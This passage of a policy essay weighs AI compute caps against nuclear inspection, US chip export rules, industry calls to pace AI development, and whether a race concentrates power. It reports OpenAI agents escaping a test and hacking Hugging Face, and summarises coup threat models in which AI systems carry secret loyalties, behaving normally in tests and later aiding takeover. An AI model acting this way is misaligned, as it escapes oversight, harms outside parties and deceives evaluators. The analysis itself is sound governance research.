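Nuclear inspections expanded along the supply chain but never reached ordinary homes. A secret bomb programme needs uranium, special equipment and skilled staff, so inspectors had no reason to watch everybody. This counts against Barnett's fear of a police state, but only while dangerous AI also needs large numbers of specialised chips.

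Data centres would be harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a training run leaves no such residue, and the model's owner could copy it to a few hard drives and delete the rest. Large clusters also work fast. With 24 hours' notice, the operator of 100,000 H100s could finish eight runs of 10^24 FLOP, at about three hours each, before inspectors arrived, so large sites would need permanent monitoring. A day's notice would matter less at a site with 100 chips, where the same run takes months, but the operator could still use the day to hide evidence.

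Unequal rules have weakened nuclear inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers decide how much inspection to accept, and the United States can exclude sites for national security reasons. Brazil has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking more of other states. If American and Chinese military data centres received the special treatment that the MIRI agreement permits, other governments would have the same excuse to refuse further inspection.

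Iran's case also suggests that enforcing nuclear controls by force can make compliance harder to verify. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by May 2026, after a further war, Iran had still not let inspectors into them. The treaty requires Iran to open its nuclear sites, so the attacks do not excuse its refusal. The bombing may have destroyed a lot of equipment, but inspectors now know less about what remains. An attack on a data centre could leave those monitoring AI equally uncertain, particularly if someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

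### What differs for AI

Peaceful nuclear energy is worth much less to countries than peaceful AI. Some 30 countries run about 440 power reactors, which supply roughly 9 percent of the world's electricity. Most countries could give up sensitive nuclear technology and buy their power elsewhere. Plan A predicts that AI and robots will do most of the world's work by 2035, so any limit on chips would affect every industry. An AI version of Article IV would therefore matter far more to poor countries than the original.

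Civilian and military uses overlap in both fields, but they are harder to tell apart in AI. Enriching uranium for a power station takes most of the work needed for a bomb, which is why governments have argued for so long over enrichment in Iran. Inspectors can still measure how far a sample has been enriched. The same AI chip can be used to answer a student's question or to contribute to a forbidden training run, and no sample from the chip would show which. Baruch admitted that the line between safe and dangerous nuclear work was "not hard and fast" and wanted officials to keep reviewing it. AI officials would have to redraw their line more often, which would give them more discretion over other people's work.

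The physics of a bomb also changes very little. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make one, and it has used that figure for decades. A compute cap has no such constant to rely on. If plutonium became more potent at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite for AI algorithms, the amount needed after five years would be

8 kg ÷ 3^5 = 8 ÷ 243 ≈ 0.033 kg, or 33 grams.

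Inspectors used to measuring material in kilograms would have to look for something that weighs as much as a small battery. Miotti acknowledges this problem and says compute is a useful measure, but governments should not rely on it alone. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would not stop progress in algorithms. The MIRI agreement's limit of 16 chips depends on its research ban, whereas the 8-kilogram threshold stayed meaningful under the NPT without a ban on physics research.

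The third difference favours an AI agreement. The NPT required most of its members to renounce weapons that others already had. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so governments could forbid it to everyone, including the leaders. Singh's article suggests this would matter. He wrote that India had joined the conventions against biological and chemical weapons because they were universal and did not discriminate. India later declared a stock of chemical weapons and destroyed it under international inspection, although it had refused for decades to join the NPT.

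A cap would be equal in this sense only if the leaders kept to it in secret as well as in public. Major powers have rarely given up a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, stresses the limits of traditional arms control in a race for human-level AI. A military exemption for the United States and China would almost exactly recreate the division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

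Even without an exemption, the cap would leave two classes of country. Those that had trained powerful models before it took effect could keep using them, much as countries that tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals. The founding countries would also have more chips and more votes. Governments could reduce this inequality by sharing existing models that were safe to share and by giving other countries a real vote. Sorting countries into tiers for access to chips, as American export rules have tried to do, would make it worse.

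Bank regulation offers a model that does not rank countries. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, considers it a closer match for AI than civil aviation, the more popular comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments kept control of their own banks but agreed on shared standards, including extra capital for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. The same approach to AI would put the strictest duties on the largest developers, wherever they were based. Most of those developers are American or Chinese, so the heaviest burden would fall on the countries that led the regime. But the banking standards are not legally binding, and each government enforces them on its own banks. That may be enough to make banks hold more capital, but it would be a weak safeguard against a government that wanted its own company to win a race to superintelligence.

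## Chip export rules and company calls for a slower pace

The United States has already sorted countries into classes by how many AI chips they may buy, without a treaty. Its export rules leave American companies free to build what they like, so they are not a slowdown regime. But the way officials have used them is some evidence of how such a regime would treat outsiders, because they rely on the same control over chip sales as the MIRI agreement and Plan A. A second partial control, a slower pace of AI development, is still mostly a proposal. Staff and executives at the leading AI companies began asking for it in 2026, and critics accused them of trying to protect their lead.

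### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, appeared a week before President Biden left office. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm's summary, exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Exceptions then divided countries into three groups, which Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* describes:

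| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18 countries, including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Exempt from the limits |
| Most other countries | About 120 | Capped |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | None |

The usual limit for a capped country was about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it. At 40 percent of top speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in

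10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

That was roughly the size of the leading developers' runs at the time. A capped country that put all its chips in one place could therefore have trained a powerful model. But it could not have kept up for long with countries that had no cap, and the United States put no cap on itself.

European Union members fell into both of the first two groups. France and Germany were exempt, while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, faced a cap, as did India, Brazil and Israel. The European Commission protested on the day of publication that some EU members would lose unrestricted access to American chips.

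Kelley Drye's summary says the public could comment on the rule until 15 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days, ending on the same date, to comply with most of it. Officials had therefore settled the tiers before they asked for comments, which was a poor way to start a fair process even if they had later changed their minds.

President Trump's administration withdrew the rule two days before the deadline. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The second criticism resembles India's complaint about the nuclear treaty. But the capped countries had no vote on the rule's withdrawal either. They got relief after an American election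 and a campaign against the rule by Nvidia, which stood to lose sales.

A control that one government imposed by regulation disappeared in four months, which offers some comfort to people who fear a permanent regime. A cap that was equally easy to repeal could not last for decades, and this helps explain why the MIRI draft makes withdrawal so hard.

Checks on chip buyers continued after the bureau withdrew the tiers. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the bureau also issued three guidance documents that gave companies more work to do to keep their technology from reaching American adversaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

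### Conditions on sales to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a successor to the H100, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra, a legal news site, reported. Until then, officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. Since 15 January 2026 they have judged each application individually if the exporter meets the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The main ones are:

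| Subject | What the exporter must provide |
|---|---|
| Customer checks | The Chinese buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and keeping out military users |
| Remote users | A list of intended users in China, Russia and six other places, or owned from there, who will rent the chips over the internet |
| Security | A description of the physical security at the buyer's site |
| Testing | Confirmation from an independent American laboratory that the chips are no more powerful than declared |
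| Supply | Evidence that no American customer will have to wait longer |
| Volume | Evidence that sales to China are no more than half of sales to American customers |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The text does not set a detailed security standard. The bureau can check the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

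The volume condition comes close to writing a frozen advantage into law. If American customers have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers may buy 500,000, so their share of the two countries' combined purchases can be at most

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

The limit is measured in computing power for each type of chip, and rises only when Americans buy more. The presumption of refusal remains for more advanced chips. Chinese companies can still catch up by using chips made in China, which the limit doesn't count, but not by buying more American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly aims to maintain American technological superiority. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a bureau statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

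This time the public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, because American export-control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

Monitoring widened between the two rules, but the new checks came with permission to buy chips that China could hardly obtain legally before. The list of remote users has no minimum customer size, so a Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s would have to name its small customers to a foreign government as well as its large ones. The exporter must also verify that neither the cloud company nor its customers will share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this requirement would stop a Chinese developer who rented the chips from publishing an open-weight model trained on them without American permission.

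These conditions are checks on customers and don't let American officials read what people type into a model. Alexander cited them in defence of Plan A because they drew so little protest. But most of the people on the lists would be Chinese and have no say in American law, so the lack of protest in the United States is weak evidence that they consent.

Some members of Congress want to track exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require these chips to have location verification within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, and officials would have to consider what other security features to require. The bill would move American officials from licensing sales to tracking chips after delivery.

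### What people at the companies asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the letter addresses, which is that no company wants to slow down alone.

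The letter's signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories also do not specify what the tools should be or who should decide when to use them.

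Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this vagueness was wise because it let people with different views of the danger sign. He quotes a first-day count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (about 2 percent). Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

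OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI had already gone further in June by calling for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. Meta's chief scientist and other senior staff signed the letter, but Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement by Meta itself.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and he had signed the letter. He gave two reasons for his September essay: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that hacked Hugging Face might do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

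1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
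3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress "will still seem fast". In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so he is asking for much less than the MIRI agreement. His plan has no fixed cap on compute.

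Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, since companies could still use the unreleased systems to build better ones. It would also widen the gap between the systems the companies have and those everyone else can use.

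Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Trump described the accord as self-policing, AP reported. The companies accept internal controls and an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

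By November, Amodei was calling for a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve AI, and the overall pace of frontier AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step through a defined procedure. This would give a federal agency some of the power over training that the MIRI agreement gives its technical body, though only over American developers.

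The elected officials who led the writing of three state AI safety laws also urged the leading laboratories to coordinate their pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) a week before Amodei's first essay. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The charge that the leaders would benefit

Critics who agree on little else suspect that the leaders want to slow everyone in order to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Anthropic is ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

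Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an Italian commentary, explains how a company could profit from rules that also bind itself. If Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily, it takes on a burden that its competitors avoid. Once the state requires evaluators everywhere, competitors must take it on too, and Anthropic has already adapted. The economist Bruce Yandle called coalitions of moral advocates and profiteers "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who supported bans on alcohol sales and the smugglers who profited from them. Il Foglio says that Amodei plays both roles.

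*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, expects the rules to crush new companies because they cannot afford to comply, and suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article also says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

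Such connections do not prove that anyone's findings are biased, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can also replace it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for a public authority, so the comparison would be closer if a regulator appointed the evaluators and charged the companies for them.

Competition law also usually prohibits rival firms from agreeing to release better products more slowly, because customers may simply get worse products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. They do not reject safety talks, but want them structured so that the companies can't use them for other purposes.

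The developer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a test of Amodei's sincerity in *An open letter to Dario*. He asks Amodei to call for a law that would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold believes this would slow development, presumably because a company could not earn back the cost of a model that its competitors could copy on the first day. It would also remove the suspicion that the leading companies were protecting their profits. However, the law would exempt models that companies keep for internal use, so they might stop selling their best models and use them for AI research instead. It would also give everyone, including criminals, any dangerous model that a company released.

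Whether a slower pace would freeze the leaders' advantage depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company scores 100 on some measure of capability and another scores 80. If a speed limit lets each improve by at most 10 points a year, the gap can't close as long as the leader improves by the full 10 points. If the limit is instead a ceiling of 110 and the second company still improves by 10 points a year, it catches up after three years.

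Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress, which would preserve the gap between leaders and followers if the limit applied equally to everyone. The limit on how fast AI can improve AI might favour companies that are behind, because the leaders have probably automated more of their research and would reach the limit first. A law could set a slower pace for the leader than for its followers, but a leader is unlikely to volunteer for that.

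### How far Amodei has answered

In his first essay, Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of wanting rules that serve its own interests. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let companies take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. This is meant to reassure companies and politicians who fear losing the race, but it confirms the critics' suspicion that those ahead could expect to stay ahead.

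In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework to accompany an earlier essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with ten employees would have nothing to comply with, and one spending $1 billion a year on research could easily afford the required risk report every six months. The framework therefore largely answers the fear that paperwork would put start-ups out of business, but a challenger that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic would come under the rules just as it started to catch up.

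Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In a post that Hot Air reproduces, he says it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Competitors did not have to match that delay, so it is real evidence that Anthropic isn't acting purely out of self-interest. But outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic sacrificed without knowing how far ahead it was.

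Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July open letter supporting open models. Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic said in a statement that it had never advocated banning them. It also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another's. Distillation can amount to copying a competitor's work, but it is also one of the cheapest ways for a weaker developer to catch up, so a crackdown would help the leading developers whatever its justification.

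The employees' letter does not address the charge, but its list of signatories offers a partial answer. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that staff of smaller laboratories, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, also signed. They would have little reason to do so if they thought the purpose was to keep their laboratories small. OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools with other laboratories and the open-source community, under the US government's leadership. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, argued that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that this requires giving the public much more information about training. Neither statement commits a company to accepting a pace that would let its competitors catch up.

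Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei treats his five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. States could then impose stricter rules than the ones Anthropic had helped to write.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China's government has little reason to see Amodei's plan as neutral. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, accused him of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory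 monopolies" and exclude it from global AI governance.

Amodei does not really dispute the first part of this, because he says openly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His third step invites China to coordinate, which counts against the charge of exclusion. But if China had to accept both a slower pace and a worse supply of chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind, and Yishan and Prakash expect it to reject any such deal.

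The two governments have started talking about AI anyway. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange. The American side called the exchange the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the China-US AI dialogue. They planned the next one for November at the latest. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay as a step towards further cooperation.

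Only two governments take part in the dialogue. That is reasonable for a hotline, which they need mainly so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. Excluding other states would be much harder to justify if the two governments began to discuss limits on AI that companies in other countries would also have to obey.

Some signatories would accept such a start. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in his comment on the letter that the United States and China seem to be "all you'd need to begin with", along with the countries they would obviously sway. This would probably work fastest, since the two countries have most of the frontier developers. The letter calls for an international effort but does not specify which governments should take part. In Amodei's second step, democracies would have a role mainly through their leading AI companies. That offers little to India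 or Brazil, which have no company at the frontier and both faced a limit on chips under the Diffusion Rule.

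## Whether an unrestricted race would concentrate power more

When critics say that a slowdown regime would concentrate power, people who propose one most often reply that a race would concentrate it more. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present path, a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps together with government agencies and with little public oversight. If the company kept it under control, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would command the most powerful technology in the world, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give governments time to prepare.

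Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their estimate of 1 to 10. The head of an AI company still depends on researchers, security staff, a board and a government that could intervene. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could leave if their companies ignored them. The estimate is plausible only if AI has replaced most of these people by the time superintelligence arrives.

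Kokotajlo expects an unrestricted race to concentrate power more. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he describes one to three companies taking all the jobs while choosing their AI systems' values behind closed doors. A slight bias in their chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing. Later, whoever commanded the robot armies would hold real power, which might mean "a few CEOs, or maybe one president". He wishes AI companies would automate other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, sums up the likely result of an uncontrolled race as "oligarchy or extinction".

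### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can delay orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

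- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers build AI systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests but later help their makers take power.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that AI might replace workforces as large as the Manhattan Project's 130,000 people at its peak or Amazon's 1.5 million. Anyone running an organization that large has to convince the staff that its work is at least acceptable. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued.

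If a developer used a secretly loyal AI system to help build later models, the system could pass its loyalty on to them, and one of those models might end up controlling military equipment. Coup plotters might not need many weapons. In several past coups, a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

This argument extrapolates from past coups, and nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI in place of people. 80,000 Hours admits that the scenarios may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It hopes armed forces will test autonomous weapons carefully but fears that competition between great powers will make them hurry, which connects the argument directly to racing.

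A race could also create the kind of central authority that critics of a slowdown fear. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, which involves no treaty or limits on computing power, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Its competitors, including Chinese ones, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2035, Apex and another company dominate the council because their AI systems both draft and evaluate its proposals.

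The MIRI agreement and Plan A would affect the three routes to a coup differently:

| Route to a coup | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers, officials and workers | Only as far as existing AI allows | Continues, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s |
| Secret loyalties | No large new models, but existing ones could already have them | Public training methods make them harder to hide, but weights and much of the data stay secret |
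| Exclusive access to the best AI | Developers may not train anything much better | Several companies reach a similar level |

Plan A does least about the loss of people's economic importance. Alexander says it would pay citizens a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. They would be rich but would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Kokotajlo himself warns that a government has less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

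To guard against coups, the plan would eventually give trustworthy AI systems control of the nuclear weapons, around 2040. Elected or unelected leaders would still make everyday decisions, but the AI would refuse to help anyone who tried to take over by force. This would be a strong safeguard if the AI were trustworthy, but if someone had secretly made it loyal to them, that person would control the weapons.

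### How concentrated AI is already

According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. The world's AI compute is much more concentrated, with three American companies controlling over two-thirds of it. If compute replaced labour as the main source of wealth, America's share of the world economy could grow enormously even if its share of compute stayed the same.

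Small differences in growth would then matter a great deal. Alexander supposes that AI lets the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have gained on China's by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3.

Models are spread more widely than chips, which is the best evidence against the prediction of a single winner. Scher and colleagues count two open-weight models among those near the frontier in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. The largest training runs then used around 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could get close to the leaders with roughly a twentieth of the computation.

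Uncapped competition produced this result, which gave customers a choice of suppliers and let anyone with suitable hardware run a good model privately. A slowdown regime that banned new open-weight models or licensed every large training run would immediately give up some of that protection to avoid a concentration of power that has not happened yet.

But the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months, might mean much more once AI did the research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that automation makes AI research ten times faster and that the leader automates six months before its nearest rival. In those six months the leader would make

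0.5 years × 10 = 5 years

of progress at the old pace. It would then have an advantage that no AI company has had over its main competitors so far. If its progress soon slowed, the rival could catch up. 80,000 Hours considers this possible and also suggests that developers might come to rely less on expensive training and more on inference, which would let more companies compete at the frontier.

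Outsiders can also misjudge the leader's advantage. They can compare the products on the market, but companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and a coup would depend on the best system anyone had in private.

### Fear of governments, companies or AI

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, objects to giving new institutions a lot of power without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He does not think wanting time to work out what to do is reason enough. He doubts that a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone how to make Claude Mythos safe, since Anthropic did not release that model until 2026. Safety methods have improved along with the models, and he expects this to continue because customers want AI they can control.

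Thomas Larsen, who worked on Plan A, replied that Tabarrok had the wrong plan in mind. Plan A would scale up quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and only then pause. Tabarrok answered that Plan A's first recommendation was still to buy time. Tabarrok has reason to want more detail about the institutions, because Plan A leaves its decision procedures open and people would have to give the Consortium power before they knew how it would use it.

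His confidence in the market is a less convincing answer to fears about coups. Customers want AI that obeys them, but so would someone planning a coup. A government might pay for systems that refused illegal orders, unless the official buying them intended to give such orders.

Waiting until the risk is very clear could also produce worse institutions. Mowshowitz argues that if people have no good tools ready when they decide to steer AI, they will use whatever bad ones are available. A government that began designing controls after a disaster would probably have less patience for courts and privacy rules than one that had years to prepare.

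Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks people's reactions to such plans depend less on how advanced they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AI taking over, companies abusing their power, or governments doing so. He rejects the idea of an overall plan and would rather let society muddle through. He also notes that governments have already adopted many measures like those Plan A recommends, although people used to think this would never happen.

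The fear of governments has far more evidence behind it than the other two fears. States killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, while the abuse of a superintelligence is still hypothetical. Someone who starts from this record can reasonably ask for better proof before giving states new powers over computing.

However, a race would not necessarily keep AI away from governments. A government could seize or absorb the winning company, as in the story of Apex. Someone who fears governments most therefore has to compare a government that inspects data centres under a treaty with one that might own the most powerful AI in the world. The inspecting government would have legal access to more information, but it would need more cooperation from others than a government that owned such an AI.

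Mowshowitz thinks people's reactions should depend mostly on whether they expect superintelligence. He suspects that some people don't believe in it because they want to keep worrying about governments, though he says he does not mean Krier. That suspicion is hard to test, and critics could reply that people who already distrust AI companies may find it easier to believe those companies are about to build something terrible.

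### Buterin on the underlying disagreement

Vitalik Buterin traces much of the dispute to different expectations about AI. Plan A's critics call it naive about cooperation between governments and a threat to freedom. He finds it striking that they do not think it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence would go well by default, and that they do not seem to regard superintelligence as a massive concentrator of power. He thinks their position makes complete sense if AI remains an ordinary technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040.

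Alexander accepts that much depends on such dates. He writes that he is "wrong about everything" if the world is heading only for a few impressive AI inventions in the 2040s.

Buterin does not know which of these scenarios is right. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive around 2030, he would be closer to Plan A, which he considers naive but less so than every alternative. Meanwhile he favours work that would help in either case, such as secure open hardware, better cryptography and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that such work is worthwhile but does not think it would be enough if superintelligence came soon.

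People also disagree about what superintelligence could do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think it would be nearly omnipotent and people who, like him, do not. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who works on deploying AI, expects slow progress because of legal liability, procurement rules and organisational habits. If they are right, a company could build a superintelligent system without gaining the power to overthrow a government. How much a race would concentrate power depends on how likely superintelligence is and how much power it would give its owners.

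### How likely superintelligence has to be

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these expectations. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a small group gains unchecked power with a probability of

- 0.5 if an unrestricted race produces superintelligence
- 0.05 if there is no regime and nobody builds superintelligence
- 0.15 under a slowdown regime

Let *p* be the probability that a race would produce superintelligence during the years the regime is meant to cover. Without a regime, the risk of concentration is

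0.5*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.45*p*.

The regime reduces the risk if 0.15 is less than this, which means that

*p* > (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

Someone who gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance would put the risk without a regime at 9.5 percent, and the regime would raise that risk. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance would put the risk without a regime at 27.5 percent, and the regime would nearly halve it. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the regime even if they agreed about everything governments and companies might do.

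Expert forecasts differ too much to settle what *p* should be. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will completely automate AI research by the end of 2028. His forecast implies a *p* far above the threshold for a regime that lasts until 2040, while someone who trusts the 2116 answer could easily have a *p* below it.

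A longer regime covers more years in which superintelligence might otherwise arrive, so *p* is higher. But it also gives officials more time to abuse their position. The 0.15 for a ten-year slowdown cannot be assumed to hold for a ban of several decades.

The threshold rises quickly if people run the regime badly. Officials might use inspection equipment against their political opponents, for example, or the two leading governments might excuse each other's violations. The next table also varies the assumed danger of the race, because close competition might leave several companies with superintelligence and make it harder for any one of them to dominate.

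| Risk under the regime | Threshold if the race risk is 0.3 | Threshold if it is 0.5 | Threshold if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (well run) | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.25 (badly run) | 80% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.35 (very badly run) | Never worthwhile | 67% | 40% |

The race risk in the table is the chance that power becomes concentrated if a race produces superintelligence. If that chance is only 0.3, a regime with a risk of 0.35 is worse than a race even when superintelligence is certain. Critics can therefore believe superintelligence is near and still reject a particular plan. Mowshowitz believes it is near, but he does not think Plan A's drawbacks are obviously small enough to accept unless one is quite confident of that. He says the drawbacks are quite real if superintelligence is not coming.

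The calculation treats every concentration of power as equally bad. If a group with superintelligence could never be removed, counting that outcome as twice as bad would lower the threshold in the original example to about 11 percent. But that adjustment would favor the regime too much if its officials could also make themselves permanent, which is what Caplan fears from a world government.

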